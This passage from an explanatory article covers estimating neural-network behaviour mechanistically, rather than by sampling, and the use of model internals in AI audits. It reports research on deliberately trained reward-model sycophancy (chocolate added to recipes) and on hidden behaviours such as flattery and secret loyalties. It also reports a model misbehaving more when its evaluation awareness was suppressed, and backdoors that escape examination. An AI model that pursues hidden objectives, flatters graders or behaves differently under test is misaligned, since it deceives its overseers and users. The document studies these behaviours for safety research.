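The Alignment Research Center, the non-profit where Wu and Hilton did their work, has the broader goal of estimating a network's average behaviour from its structure, without relying on a sample of runs. Its paper *Competing with sampling* calls such estimates mechanistic and explains how they differ from sampling. Suppose a network outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs, out of 2ⁿ possible ones. Sampling gives an average of 1, on the assumption that the 100 are representative. A mechanistic estimator whose only explanation of the network predicts an average of 0 would add just the 100 known cases and return 100/2ⁿ, because nothing in that explanation implies that other inputs would also give 1.

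Knowing a network's structure can greatly reduce the number of runs needed to estimate the probability of a rare failure. Suppose a catastrophe requires three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, and someone can show from the weights that the three are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million samples, while observing the catastrophe directly would take around 10¹⁸.

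The organisation's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that a mechanistic estimate can always do at least as well as sampling with the same amount of computing. The average of N random runs has an expected squared error equal to the variance of the output divided by N. The conjecture states that for every type of network there is an estimator that takes no longer than about N runs and achieves

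expected squared error ≤ variance of the output / N,

provided that it also receives a suitable explanation of the network, no longer than roughly the weights themselves. The explanation could cheat by simply containing the answer, so the estimator must be accurate on average over many randomly chosen questions about the network.

People don't have to read the explanation, since a program will use it. The Alignment Research Center expects most networks to be too complicated for people to understand fully. It hopes to build the explanation during training, using about as much computation as the training itself. But it has no formal definition of "mechanistic" and no proof of the conjecture. If the conjecture is true, it has surprising consequences. For example, one could estimate how often one chess network beats another without having them play.

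The organisation confirmed the idea for one class of networks in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), which studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random weights and inputs that followed bell curves. MLPs are plain networks in which every unit feeds into every unit of the next layer. The toy network from the start of this section shows the basic idea. If x₁ and x₂ are independent and follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ both have a standard deviation of √2. The average of a ReLU whose input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ is σ/√(2π), which is 0.56 for both. The average of y is therefore exactly 0. Estimating the same average from ten thousand random runs would give a standard error of about 0.012.

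In deeper layers, the values no longer follow exact bell curves, and they depend on one another. The method therefore carries summary numbers, called cumulants, from each layer to the next. First- and second-order cumulants are the averages, variances and covariances, while higher orders describe departures from a bell curve. Including more orders takes more computing but makes the estimate more accurate if the network is wide enough.

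Wu and colleagues proved that for a fixed number of layers and a high enough accuracy, the method needs less computing than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof covers units whose output is a polynomial in their input, but the main experiments used ReLUs. In networks with 256 units per layer, the best versions outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the most elaborate version did worse than sampling.

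The method did particularly well on rare events. Using about as much computing as 5,695 random runs, it estimated probabilities of around two in a million with a typical error below 30%. Sampling with the same amount of computing would nearly always give an estimate of zero. However, these comparisons count arithmetic operations. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the new algorithms often take longer to run than sampling, because nobody has seriously tried to optimise them.

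A network with random weights has learned nothing, so these estimates have no direct use for a hospital or a chatbot company. Training strengthens particular patterns among the units, and these may affect the high-order cumulants that the method leaves out. Wu and colleagues expect an estimator for trained networks to need a record of how training changed the weights. *Competing with sampling* reports substantial progress, but no complete solution, for a network with one very wide hidden layer in which only the last set of weights is trained. Language models, by contrast, have dozens of layers and are trained throughout.

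If the approach did work for such models, developers could train them by adjusting the weights to reduce the estimated probability of a dangerous action, even if that action had never occurred in training. In a first experiment, Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a network with eight units per layer to imitate one with 16. The training worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

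### Does access to the inside help auditors?

No one can yet make calculations like these for a whole commercial model, but auditors can use its weights in other ways. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that outsiders who see only outputs will miss problems. With the weights, auditors can use gradients to search for prompts that cause failures, study parts of the model separately, and train the model a little further to see whether it has abilities it doesn't normally show. The researchers also want auditors to see training data and internal documents. Because companies fear leaks, they suggest safeguards such as secure sites and legal agreements.

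An experiment at Anthropic tested how much access to a network's internals helps. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to please reward models, the programs that grade answers during training, even where the grades are mistaken. For instance, the model had read that these programs favour recipes with chocolate, and it added chocolate where it didn't belong. Four teams then tried to discover the hidden objective without knowing how the model had been trained. The three teams with access to the weights and the training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only send prompts and read the answers, failed.

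This fits Casper and colleagues' argument but is weak evidence for it. If the four teams were equally able, access made no difference, and exactly one team failed, there would still be a one-in-four chance that it was the team without access. The experiment also can't separate the value of having the weights from the value of having the training data, which contained documents about the mistaken grades.

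*AuditBench* (2026), a larger comparison, tested tools on 56 language models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, that direct questions don't reveal. Another language model investigated them using different sets of tools. White-box tools sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with black-box tools that used other language models to generate varied prompts. Some tools that produced useful evidence when tested separately did not help the investigator reach the right conclusion.

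The benchmark shows that better prompting can help an auditor more than access to the weights, at least with current tools. It is less informative about failures that are triggered very rarely, because it tests behaviours such as flattery, which show up in many conversations.

Access to activations also allows experiments that are impossible from outside. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes an experiment on evaluation awareness in which researchers suppressed patterns of activation associated with recognising artificial situations. In some tests, the model then misbehaved more often. A tester who saw only the outputs would have had to accept the original, better behaviour as representative. But suppressing activations can have side effects, so the altered model's behaviour doesn't directly measure how the original behaves in real use.

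### How far can anyone rely on an explanation?

Sceptics object that explanations of large models cover only a fraction of what happens inside them. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced how one of Anthropic's models reached its answers, and reported satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. An explanation of one answer may also not apply to similar prompts. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes methods meant to extend such findings from a single input to a range of nearby ones. Its exact method for the first layer checks every corner of that range, so the number of checks doubles with each direction in which the input can vary, reaching 65,536 at sixteen directions. The paper uses looser bounds for harder cases.

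Partial explanations can still expose faults, as they did in the COVID-19 networks. But if the researchers had found no misleading cue, they could have overlooked one that the networks depended on. A partial explanation can therefore justify rejecting a network more easily than approving one.

An explanation can also look convincing and be wrong. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones and found that some popular explanation methods still produced similar heatmaps. Those maps reflected the image more than anything the network had learned. The best safeguard is to test explanations by experiment, as the COVID-19 researchers did when they swapped the markers. Compact proofs are a stricter test, but so far they work only for tiny networks.

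Methods for reading activations also need validation and error bars. Suppose a detector that reads a chatbot's activations catches 95% of deliberately deceptive answers and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. If one answer in 10,000 is deceptive, fewer than one alarm in 100 will be genuine. The 95% rate would itself have to be measured on labelled examples, which developers can usually get only by instructing or training a model to deceive. Nobody knows whether spontaneous deception would look the same inside the network, so the detector has the same problem with distribution shift as the network it monitors.

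The detector can still be useful, because it may fail in different cases from an ordinary test. If an output test misses 10% of deceptive answers, the detector misses 5%, and their errors are independent, together they miss only 0.5%. Independence needs checking too, because someone who wants to hide a behaviour may be able to hide it from both. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions and for certain simple training methods, a hidden trigger can escape any practical examination, even by someone with all the weights.

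The objection about scale is the hardest to answer at present. Gross and colleagues' networks had one layer, and the language models in the studies of rare outputs had at most four. The researchers treat these results as early steps. More computing power alone won't be enough, because worst-case errors accumulate from layer to layer and trained weights don't behave like random ones. The Alignment Research Center replies that people needn't understand a network if a program can find and use the explanation. It is still only a hope that a program could do this for trained networks of realistic size.

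Even a complete explanation of a network would not fully answer the hospital's question. Calculating an error rate from the weights also requires specifying which inputs the network will receive and what the right answers are. Wu and colleagues can do this for random numbers drawn from a bell curve, and they suggest board games, formal mathematics and simulated environments as other suitable cases. No formula describes medical scans and their correct diagnoses, so the hospital would still have to collect both from its own patients.
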